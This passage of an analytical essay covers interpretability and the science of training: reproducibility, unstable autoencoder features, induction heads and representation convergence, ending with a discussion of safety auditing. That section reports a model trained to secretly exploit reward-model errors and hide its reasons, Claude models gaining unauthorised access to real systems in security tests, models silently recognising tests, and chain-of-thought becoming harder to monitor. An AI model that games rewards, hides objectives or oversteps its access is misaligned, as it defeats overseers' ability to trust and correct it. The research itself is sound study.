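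One example is the prediction of civil wars. Political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models predicted them much better than traditional statistics did. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so each set contained traces of the other. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected this leakage and similar errors, the complex models lost their advantage. In a 2023 paper, they listed 17 fields in which researchers had found leakage, affecting 294 papers.

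The false claims in these studies are about wars or diseases, and political scientists and doctors can correct them by handling their data properly. A programme to prevent such errors would be worth funding, but it would not explain how any AI model works.

Language models have their own leakage problem, called contamination. Benchmark questions often appear on the internet and get into the training text, which raises the model's score without making it more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan could find the leaks in the civil war studies because they had the data. Researchers outside an AI company usually cannot search its models' training text, so they cannot rule out contamination.

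### Remedies

Fully open models, which come with their training data, code and checkpoints as well as their weights, solve the most reproducibility problems at once. Pythia is fully open, so Lesci and colleagues were able to re-test its makers' first result on memorisation, and they overturned it. Olmo, a larger and more modern model, comes with similar materials.

Checkpoints from one training run all share one seed. Researchers later trained Pythia models at five small sizes with nine more seeds each, but the largest has only 410 million weights. Finding out what a different seed would have done in a model the size of Olmo 3 requires paying for another training run.

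Preregistration means recording a hypothesis and a planned analysis before seeing the results. It stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. It suits questions such as whether models memorise more of what they read late in training, but it suits exploration less well. Nobody could have preregistered the discovery that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, although the researchers could have preregistered the tests that followed. Cheating is also easier than in medicine, because a researcher can run a small experiment in an afternoon and register the hypothesis after seeing the result.

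Conferences also rely on checklists, in which researchers state what they have released and how they ran their experiments. Reporting is getting better. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) reviewed 177 studies that used language models and found that the share reporting the model's settings rose from 31% in 2023 to 58% in 2025. But Iversen and colleagues note that conferences rarely check the checklist answers. The ACM awards badges to papers with reusable materials, but Angermeir and colleagues found that about half of the papers with such a badge no longer met its requirements a year later. Automated audits could help because they check the code itself and can be repeated each year.

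All these remedies depend on someone wanting to do the checking, which brings little reward. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025) proposes giving critics a regular place to publish, because a celebrated but flawed paper wastes the time of everyone who builds on it. NeurIPS took a step in this direction in 2026 by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track. *MLRC 2026* (2026) invites studies whether they confirm or contradict the original result. The track accepted 16 papers, while the main conference had more than 3,400 the year before. At least four of the 16 re-examine interpretability research, and two teams independently re-tested the same method.

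Freezing the version works well for open-weight models because anyone can keep a copy of the file. With a closed model, researchers can ask for a dated version, and OpenAI promises not to make changes that would affect its outputs. Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown how well OpenAI keeps this promise. The company can also withdraw the version at any time.

For frontier models, the remedies can at best make findings about the finished model repeatable. A company could keep old versions available to researchers, run them on servers that always give the same answer to the same prompt, and let outsiders measure the activations. None of this would let outsiders repeat the training. The company has little reason to repeat it either, because a second run with a new seed would cost about as much as the first and probably produce a model no better.

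Claims about how training shaped a frontier model tend to rest on a single run that only its owner can examine. Outsiders can try the same experiment on an open model, as vigji did with Olmo 3 after Apollo and OpenAI had tested o3 for reward-seeking. The results differed, and without o3's checkpoints outsiders can't tell whether that is because the models differ or because the original result wouldn't hold up if the experiment were repeated.

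## Whether findings about one model hold for the next

A biologist who dissects one frog can expect the next to have its heart in the same place, but AI researchers can't assume that a finding about one model holds for the next. Lindsey and colleagues published their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, and by December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team was concerned about Claude Mythos 5.2. Even a finding that anyone can reproduce is of limited use to a science if it holds for only one model and companies replace that model within months.

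### Herbert Simon on the science of artefacts

The same problem arises with everything people make. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, Herbert Simon (1996) contrasts natural things, which follow natural law and seem as if they could not be otherwise, with artefacts, which people shape for a purpose and could have made differently. He thought the real difficulty was how to make empirical claims about artefacts at all.

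Herbert Simon's answer came from studying organisations and economics. Economists used to imagine a perfectly rational buyer, who adapts so well to the market that his behaviour reveals only the market and not how his mind works. Real people adapt imperfectly, and their failures reveal how their minds work. Simon thought these limits gave a science of artificial things something lasting to study. By the same reasoning, a model that predicted text perfectly would mostly teach researchers about text. They learn about the network from what it can't learn or learns only late in training.

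An artefact can have regularities that its designers did not give it. This answers a possible objection that researchers who study AI models will only rediscover the decisions of a few companies. Herbert Simon gave the example of early time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once. Engineers had designed every part, but most of the first systems had serious faults and most forecasts of their performance were badly wrong. The designers of a neural network have even less control, because training sets the weights.

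A weaker version of the objection, that some findings may hold only for models built with current methods, is harder to dismiss. Jamie Simon and colleagues, who proposed learning mechanics, count behaviours that many systems share as evidence that a theory is possible. They also observe that such behaviours have become more common as developers have settled on the same methods. Most language models are now transformers trained on much of the same internet text, and a regularity that depends on those choices could vanish if developers made different ones. It would still be worth knowing, just as facts that hold only for mammals are, but researchers would have to say which models it covers.

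### Features that depend on the seed

Some findings do not hold even when the same model is analysed again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into features, on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same data in the same order. They differed only in the seed that set their starting weights.

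Paulo and Belrose then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs with the highest overall cosine similarity. This is 1 for two features that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They did the pairing twice, once using the directions that detect features and once using the directions that rebuild the activations. They called a feature shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. That threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but only 42% of the features counted as shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

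With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia autoencoder still had no match in any of the other eight autoencoders. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher using a different seed could easily have missed it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model really uses.

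Autoencoders with more features overlap less, while longer training increases the overlap. An older design is also more stable, and earlier studies that used it with fewer features on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Few features were close to that average, however, because many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

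The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them also damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features from different runs pointed in different directions but occupied much the same region of the space of possible activations. The region seems to be a property of GPT-2, whereas the individual features partly reflect the autoencoder. It is rather large, though, with an effective size of about three-fifths of the available dimensions.

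### The untrained network as a control

A finding can also hold in every model for an uninteresting reason. If researchers find a feature for the word "the" in 50 models, this could mean that the models learned similar things, or merely that they were all trained on English text.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by training autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They kept the network's design, the text and the method of analysis the same. Anything found equally in the trained and random networks is therefore no evidence of learning, just as recovery is no evidence that a drug works if it is equally common among patients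 on a placebo.

The choice of random weights matters because trained weights may be much larger or smaller overall than the weights a model started with, and that alone could change the results. This applies to Pythia's actual starting weights, which Heap and colleagues also tested. In a cruder control, they kept the trained weights but fed the network fresh noise in place of each word, so that two occurrences of "cat" had nothing in common. A method can beat this control just by detecting that the same word has appeared twice.

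To score the features, a language model wrote an explanation of each one and then used it to judge whether the words highlighted in a text were the right ones. In the largest Pythia model, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained network, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smaller models, features from the trained network scored more clearly above those from the random networks.

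Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve structure already in language. Any one sentence contains very few of the possible words and topics, and sparse autoencoders are good at finding this kind of pattern. The features may therefore be real, but they describe the text more than anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while those in the random networks still responded to only one word or a few. The study therefore does not show that autoencoders fail on trained models, but a researcher who claims that a model has learned a feature should use a measure on which an untrained network does badly.

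In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the model. They either fixed that part at its random values or let it change only slightly during training. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The team also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. If features from ten models all pass such tests, the tests may be too easy.

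### How an induction head works

Findings about induction heads have held up much better from one model to the next. An attention head is a component that picks out certain earlier tokens and copies information from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two such heads work together. Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next word.

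1. A head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token's activations. The activations at "sat" now record that it came after "cat".
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer searches for a token that came after "cat", and finds "sat".
3. This second head, the induction head, raises the probability of "sat" as the next word.

The procedure works for any tokens, and Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated random sequences, where knowing English doesn't help. The procedure also causes a recognisable mistake. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there when induction heads formed during training.

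Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The researchers measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and ended at roughly the same value in models of many sizes. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

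Models with a single layer never formed induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer could combine each token with the token before it, single-layer models also became good at in-context learning. This is the kind of limit Herbert Simon had in mind, since it comes from the network's structure and would apply whatever text the model was trained on.

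The evidence is weaker for large models. When Olsson and colleagues switched off the induction heads in small models, in-context learning fell sharply, but they had only correlations for the largest models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment on newer models, using artificial sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but still beat chance, so it may have had another way to do part of the task. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

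Theorists have also begun to explain when induction heads appear. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training moves the weights in only 19 dimensions, and found in experiments that three of these account for the induction head. The time it takes to form grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it. This result would apply to every training run of that kind, though commercial models are much more complicated.

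### Heads that change roles

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits in Pythia models across 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the circuit for this task, one group of heads, which includes induction heads, detects that "John" has appeared twice. A second group uses this to steer attention away from "John", and a third, the name-mover heads, copies the remaining name.

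Individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another task uses heads that predict the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The main head of this kind, in layer 5, lost the role late in training, just as a head in layer 11 took it over.

The model went on solving the tasks, so Tigges and colleagues checked whether its method had changed. They worked out the three steps that the fully trained model used for "John and Mary", then measured how much the answer depended on each step at earlier checkpoints. Once the circuit had formed, this dependence was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. It did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles. Models with up to 2.8 billion weights used broadly the same steps, although the larger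 ones also used a type of head that the circuit in Pythia 160M lacked.

This is good evidence that a model can keep using the same method when different parts carry it out, but it is not a very demanding test of whether findings transfer between models. All the Pythia models share a design and were trained on the same text. The tasks also had to be easy enough for small models to do, and Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks may allow more varied methods.

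### Whether models come to represent things alike

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the more ambitious Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as different models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way. A model's representation of an input is the list of activations the model computes for that input. If the hypothesis is right, the representations of even a model that processes only pictures and a model that processes only text will become more alike.

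Researchers compare how each model arranges a set of items, because such lists differ in length between models and can't be compared number by number. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) used 1,024 pictures with captions. One measure takes the ten pictures that a vision model places closest to a given picture, and the ten captions that a language model places closest to that picture's caption. If three of the ten captions belong to those pictures, the item scores 0.3. By chance, the average would be about 0.01. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare how similar each model makes each pair of items.

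Gröger and colleagues found that larger models can appear more alike than smaller ones even when they are not. Measures such as CKA give two unrelated representations a positive score, which rises with the length of the lists of numbers being compared. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. There are 144 possible pairs for two models with 12 layers each and 2,304 for two with 48, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

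To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is a score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score $s$ of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if $\tau$ is 0.4, but 0.47 if $\tau$ is 0.05. The team applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of vision and language models, and calculated how strongly the scores rose with the language model's ability.

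| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall shape of the two arrangements | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Which items are closest to each other | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Better models were thus more similar in which items they placed close together, but there was little evidence that their overall arrangements were becoming alike. Exact distances differed between models, even for close neighbours.

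In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues objected that this comparison mixed up two differences. The measure that held up covers only close neighbours and ignores distances, and either could be the reason it held up. They therefore devised a measure that covers the whole arrangement but still ignores distances. They joined all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, then checked which links two models had in common. After the same correction, agreement on the links still rose with the models' ability. Agreement weakened, both for this network and for close neighbours, when the researchers also required the distances to match.

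This supports the view that models converge on relations more than on distances. But the new measure is less global than it seems, because the shortest network always links each item to its nearest neighbour. More than half of the network's links therefore join nearest neighbours, and Gröger and colleagues had already found agreement about close neighbours.

If the result holds, a researcher can expect a good new model to place a dog near other dogs, but will have to measure the distances again. It is also unclear why models converge. It may be because they have learned the same facts about the world, or because they were trained on similar data.

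### Laws at some levels of description

To reconcile these results, Biderman and colleagues argue that a theory should describe mechanisms in terms of what stays the same, and that a statement like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level. For the Pythia circuits, the sequence of steps stays the same. For representations, it seems to be which items are neighbours.

The proposal is attractive, but it could give researchers an excuse to describe a finding more vaguely whenever it fails to transfer, until it fits again. For example, "Language models use earlier words to predict later ones" is true of every language model and rules out almost nothing. Tigges and colleagues avoided this problem by settling on the three steps before testing them at other checkpoints, where those steps might not have held.

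High-level mechanisms can vary between models as well. Li and colleagues, cited by Biderman and colleagues, trained hundreds of small models and found that differences in their attention patterns correlated with differences in how they handled unfamiliar inputs. This complicates safety research, where unfamiliar inputs matter most, because a description general enough to fit all the models might leave out the differences an auditor needs to know about.

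The right level also depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to stop one checkpoint of Pythia 160M from copying names needs to know about head 6 in layer 4, and will have to look again after more training.

### Reasoning models and agents

The direct tests of these findings mostly used small or old models. Tigges and colleagues traced circuits only in models with up to 2.8 billion weights, and only during pre-training. Gröger and colleagues used language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which date from 2022 and 2023. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning on texts of 512 tokens. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and an agent may work through a much longer record of its own actions. Developers also train reasoning models and agents with reinforcement learning, which could change how these models use circuits from pre-training.

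Some of the findings may well carry over. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a pre-trained model, which should already have induction heads, and these would often be useful to an agent that has to copy file names and commands from earlier in its record. But models seem to rely less on induction heads for tasks already stored in their weights, so the heads could still be present after reinforcement learning but matter less.

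Evidence from research on reinforcement learning is mixed. Reinforcement learning changed the weights in the same simple pattern in all 13 models tested, but the growing reward-seeking seen in o3 did not appear in Olmo 3.

Researchers could settle much of the question for induction heads by repeating the switch-off experiment on an open-weight reasoning model. They would switch off its induction heads during a long task and compare the drop in performance with the drop from switching off the same number of other heads.

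## What understanding has yielded so far

A finding that holds for only some models can still be worth paying for if it is useful. Developers might use it to train models more cheaply, and auditors to find dangers that ordinary tests miss. Companies might also use it to build more powerful AI before anyone can make that AI safe. Some of these results owe little to understanding, because engineers could have got them by trying things and recording the scores.

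### Savings in training

Companies rely heavily on scaling laws. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company forecast the model's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing. A year later Meta fitted a scaling law to small runs and extended it to the computing budget for its largest Llama 3 model. The law gave an optimal size of 402 billion weights, and Meta chose 405 billion. There is less evidence that such forecasts also help laboratories catch faults early in a run, since Biderman and colleagues seem to know this only from private conversations.

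The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of what this planning saves. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's penalties for limited weights and limited text add up to 0.156. A model as large as Gopher, with 280 billion weights, has a size penalty of only 0.050. It would therefore reach the same loss once its text penalty fell to 0.106, which takes about 540 billion tokens. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the ratio of the two costs is

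$$\frac{280 \text{ billion} \times 540 \text{ billion}}{70 \text{ billion} \times 1{,}400 \text{ billion}} \approx 1.5$$

Training a model of Gopher's size would take about 50% more compute to reach the same loss as a model a quarter as large. The larger model would also need about four times as much compute for every token it later produced, because each token is processed by four times as many weights.

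DeepMind's researchers achieved that saving through measurement and did not need to know why the loss follows a power law.

Theory has been more useful for choosing learning rates. In 2022 Yang and colleagues used µP, their method for carrying settings from a small model to a large one, to tune a model with 40 million weights. They then used the same settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, which did better than the published version. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run, whereas testing each setting on the full-sized model would have taken as much as the run itself.

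But nobody would search that way, so the fairer comparison is with a search that takes little computing and uses no theory, such as the one the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2024. Its engineers found the best learning rate and batch size for several small amounts of computing, fitted a trend and extended it to larger amounts. µP has a more modest advantage over this method. It gives engineers the right adjustment for each part of the network in advance, so they don't have to find the trend again for every new design.

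Theorists have also helped to design optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in the weights. One called Muon treats each table of weights as a unit and evens out the change to it, so that a few strong directions don't dominate. Its designers drew on mathematical work on how to measure the size of a change to a layer. In 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported that Muon reached the same loss as the usual optimiser with about 52% of the computing.

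Later that year Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared ten optimisers, including the usual one, after carefully tuning each. The best new ones were 1.4 times as fast as the usual one in models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. They concluded that many earlier claims were exaggerated because the new optimisers had been compared with poorly tuned rivals. Saving about 10% on a very expensive run is still a lot of money, though far less than saving half.

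Simon and colleagues list scaling laws, the transfer of learning rates and new optimisers among the practical benefits of theory. Scaling laws have probably saved the most, but they are a benefit of theory only if a fitted curve counts as theory.

### The search for a hidden objective

Safety researchers have fewer quantitative results. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes their best-known experiment, a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. One group trained a model to have a secret objective, and four teams who knew nothing about the training tried to find out what was wrong with it.

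The secret objective was to get high scores from reward models, programs that imitate human judgements to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a recipe a higher score if it contains chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles and papers describing these mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide its reasons.

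The model also exploited the other five, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so, and it exploited new mistakes described in a prompt. This is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective rather than 47 separate habits.

Three of the four teams could search the training text, in which one document in 10,000 described the invented mistakes. Timing stopped when a team discovered that the model had learned about these mistakes.

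| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders | A feature that responded to the planted documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders | Odd behaviour, then a similar feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no autoencoders | Suspicious words in the model's answers, then a search of the data | 10 |
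| 4 | Questions to the model only | None | More than 70 |

The first three teams succeeded. The fourth, all researchers from outside Anthropic, identified less than 15% of the odd behaviours and did not find their cause.

In one audit, a researcher using a sparse autoencoder found the answer in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through almost 200 of the features that became active before reaching the one that mattered. Marks and colleagues later typed the same sentence into an ordinary search program that ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and a planted document came 20th. The program had never had contact with the model, so this part of the audit did not require looking inside the model.

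The third team's success also suggests that access to the training data mattered more than access to the model's internals. Its members had the weights but in practice only asked the model questions, as the fourth team did. In some cases they wrote the opening of the model's answer, as if it were a private note about what not to mention, and let the model continue. About 11% of the continuations mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them. The main difference between the two teams was that the third could then search the training data. The teams also differed in size and experience, so the comparison is rough.

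The autoencoders did have one advantage, as their features could reveal the connection from an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with misplaced chocolate. The search program usually failed when the query was an example instead of a description. Marks and colleagues also looked at the marker that opens the model's turn in a conversation. In 100 ordinary chats, 83 features were active on more than 90% of these markers, and two of those features concerned the reward models' mistakes. But the researchers already knew the secret when they tried this. They conclude that interpretability can help auditors in principle, and that more blind trials are needed to show whether it does in practice.

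A real hidden objective might also be harder to find, because no training document would describe it explicitly. That would hurt the search program most. It would also make the features harder to interpret, since researchers label them by reading the training texts that activate them.

Four teams are far too few to show whether interpretability tools help auditors. If auditors succeeded 60% of the time with simple tools and 80% of the time with interpretability tools as well, an experimenter would need about 80 audits of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Other researchers can now run such trials. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a public copy of the model with the secret objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) added 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden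 behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

An auditor who already knows what to look for can train a simple probe on a model's activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than such probes at detecting harmful requests, including those that use a jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's refusals).

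The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The test set had different jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request to put a harmful sentence into capital letters. The team hoped that a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

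Classifiers built on an autoencoder's features did worse than simple probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used the single best feature could not learn even the training examples. One that used about 20 features learned them, but did distinctly worse than the probes on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations than on the originals, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information that the task needed.

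The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in its data. The harmful and harmless prompts had come from different collections, and small formatting differences, such as a closing bracket, revealed which prompts were harmful. The team removed these differences before the comparison, and this may have helped the simple probes too. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the flaw without an autoencoder, given more time.

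Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on other tasks, including the search for accidental patterns. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they admit that promising results repeatedly misled them at first, and that the autoencoder's advantage disappeared each time they worked hard on a simpler rival method. The optimiser comparisons had gone wrong in the same way, so a funder who hears that a new tool beats the old one should ask how much effort went into improving the old one.

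Both kinds of classifier read the model's activations, so the DeepMind result shows that activations can be very informative and can be read with little computation. It is not evidence against looking inside models. But a probe needs labelled examples, and the auditors in Anthropic's game had none because they didn't know the objective. Sparse autoencoders are therefore more promising for exploring than for monitoring a known danger, and Smith and colleagues still recommend them for investigating unexplained failures.

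### Decisions about releasing models

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, is the clearest recent case in which interpretability gave a developer information that tests could not. The audit showed that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic could eventually have found this by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, but only once the model was in use.

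The finding changed how much weight the tests deserved, but it did not stop the release. Knowing about a fault does not guarantee that a company will contain it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. An outside company had set up the test environment wrongly, which left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems with the models in earlier reports.

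People also disagreed about what the incidents meant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress to see the incidents as a result of the wrong set-up, not as evidence of misaligned goals, a statement it later retreated from. A trustworthy account of why the models acted as they did would have helped, because the two explanations call for different remedies.

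Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much a safety argument depends on knowledge that researchers don't yet have. One of its central claims is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The company supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained these models, and an assessment of the finished models. A science of training would bear directly on the analysis of training, where Anthropic concludes only that the training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such a problem.

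METR reviewed the argument in October, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

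This kind of reason stops holding as models improve. Showing that a model had no hidden objective would be reassuring even if the model were very capable, but neither interpretability nor the study of training can do that yet. In some areas, models may already be close to the point where the reason no longer holds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, covers the danger that AI speeds up its own development. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

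One of the simplest ways to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes out. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Research at OpenAI has helped to explain why. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better after pre-training can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can each give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but together they suggest that monitoring will get harder as models grow. Developers can therefore start work on alternatives before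 written reasoning becomes useless.

### Safety by trial and error

Developers can also make models score better on safety tests without finding out why the models misbehave. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations. For each kind, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models to do better on public benchmarks. It raised the scores for all ten without making the models less capable.

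No interpretability result comes close to this on paper, but it is hard to know what the scores mean. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. She adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.

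Researchers can reduce this worry with more measurement, by keeping some benchmarks secret and checking whether a fix also helps on those. This works for failures that are the same inside and outside a test, such as leaking a private address, but not for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, since it may detect the secret ones too. In that case, researchers have to look at the model's activations or observe it when nothing suggests a test.

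### Whether the same knowledge speeds up dangerous AI

Any knowledge of how training produces abilities can help a company produce more of them. People who worry about this expect the gains in ability to arrive before the gains in safety. An engineer can put a better optimiser to work within weeks, and the company profits at once. A safety finding usually needs years of further work, and then a company willing to act on it, perhaps to the detriment of a product. Public funding could make matters worse, because publicly funded researchers are expected to publish, and even developers that do no safety research can read their work.

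Past results provide some support for this. Scaling laws, µP and Muon all help companies get a better model from the same budget, and research on the dynamics of reinforcement learning has also produced a way to speed it up.

Interpretability has also helped researchers design a model component. In 2022 Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues wanted an alternative to attention that needed less computation. They tested existing alternatives on small artificial tasks, including one based on what induction heads do. The alternatives did badly, so the team designed a component called H3 that could do the tasks. A 125-million-weight model that combined H3 with two attention layers predicted web text better than an ordinary transformer. Several open-weight models now use later designs from the same line of research.

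Companies clearly believe that sharing some knowledge would endanger at least their own position. For example, when METR assessed Anthropic's research, Anthropic cut details about its own operations from the assessment. But interpretability papers may be far less useful to a rival than those details, and Anthropic has published a great deal of interpretability research.

The main reply is that safety has more to gain from understanding. Engineers can often tell within days, from the loss or a benchmark, whether a change has made a model more capable. Trial and error therefore works well for them, and capabilities have advanced very fast while theory played little part in daily practice. Safety researchers often have no score they can trust, so they need explanations that engineers can do without. Simon and colleagues add that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody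 can clearly describe.

This reply is strongest for findings about what a particular model is hiding. Knowing that a model recognised a test does little to help a company make it more capable. The reply is weaker for the study of training, where a single equation may be useful for both safety and capabilities. Even there, some knowledge is more useful for safety, such as an account of which training conditions make models seek reward.

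Which side is right depends on how much the research speeds up dangerous AI and how much it speeds up safety methods. Suppose dangerous AI is four years away and adequate safety methods are six years away. If the research brings dangerous AI forward by a year and the safety methods by a year and a half, the gap shrinks from two years to a year and a half. If it brings the safety methods forward by only six months, the gap grows to two and a half years. In both cases governments have a year less to prepare, which counts against the research even when the gap shrinks.

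Nobody has measured either quantity, but researchers could collect evidence on both. To estimate the effect on capabilities, they could take a current training recipe, replace each part that came from theory with the best setting a search of equal cost can find, and measure how much more computing the model then needs. They could also trace which published findings appear in the recipes developers disclose.

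For safety, blind audits with and without interpretability tools would show how many more hidden objectives auditors find with the tools. Companies could also record, for each release, which evidence changed the decision and whether a cheaper test would have found the same evidence. The companies hold most of these records. Cotra makes the related argument that evidence about risk should be public, because nobody can develop safety standards while the evidence is private judgement.

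## Where research money goes now

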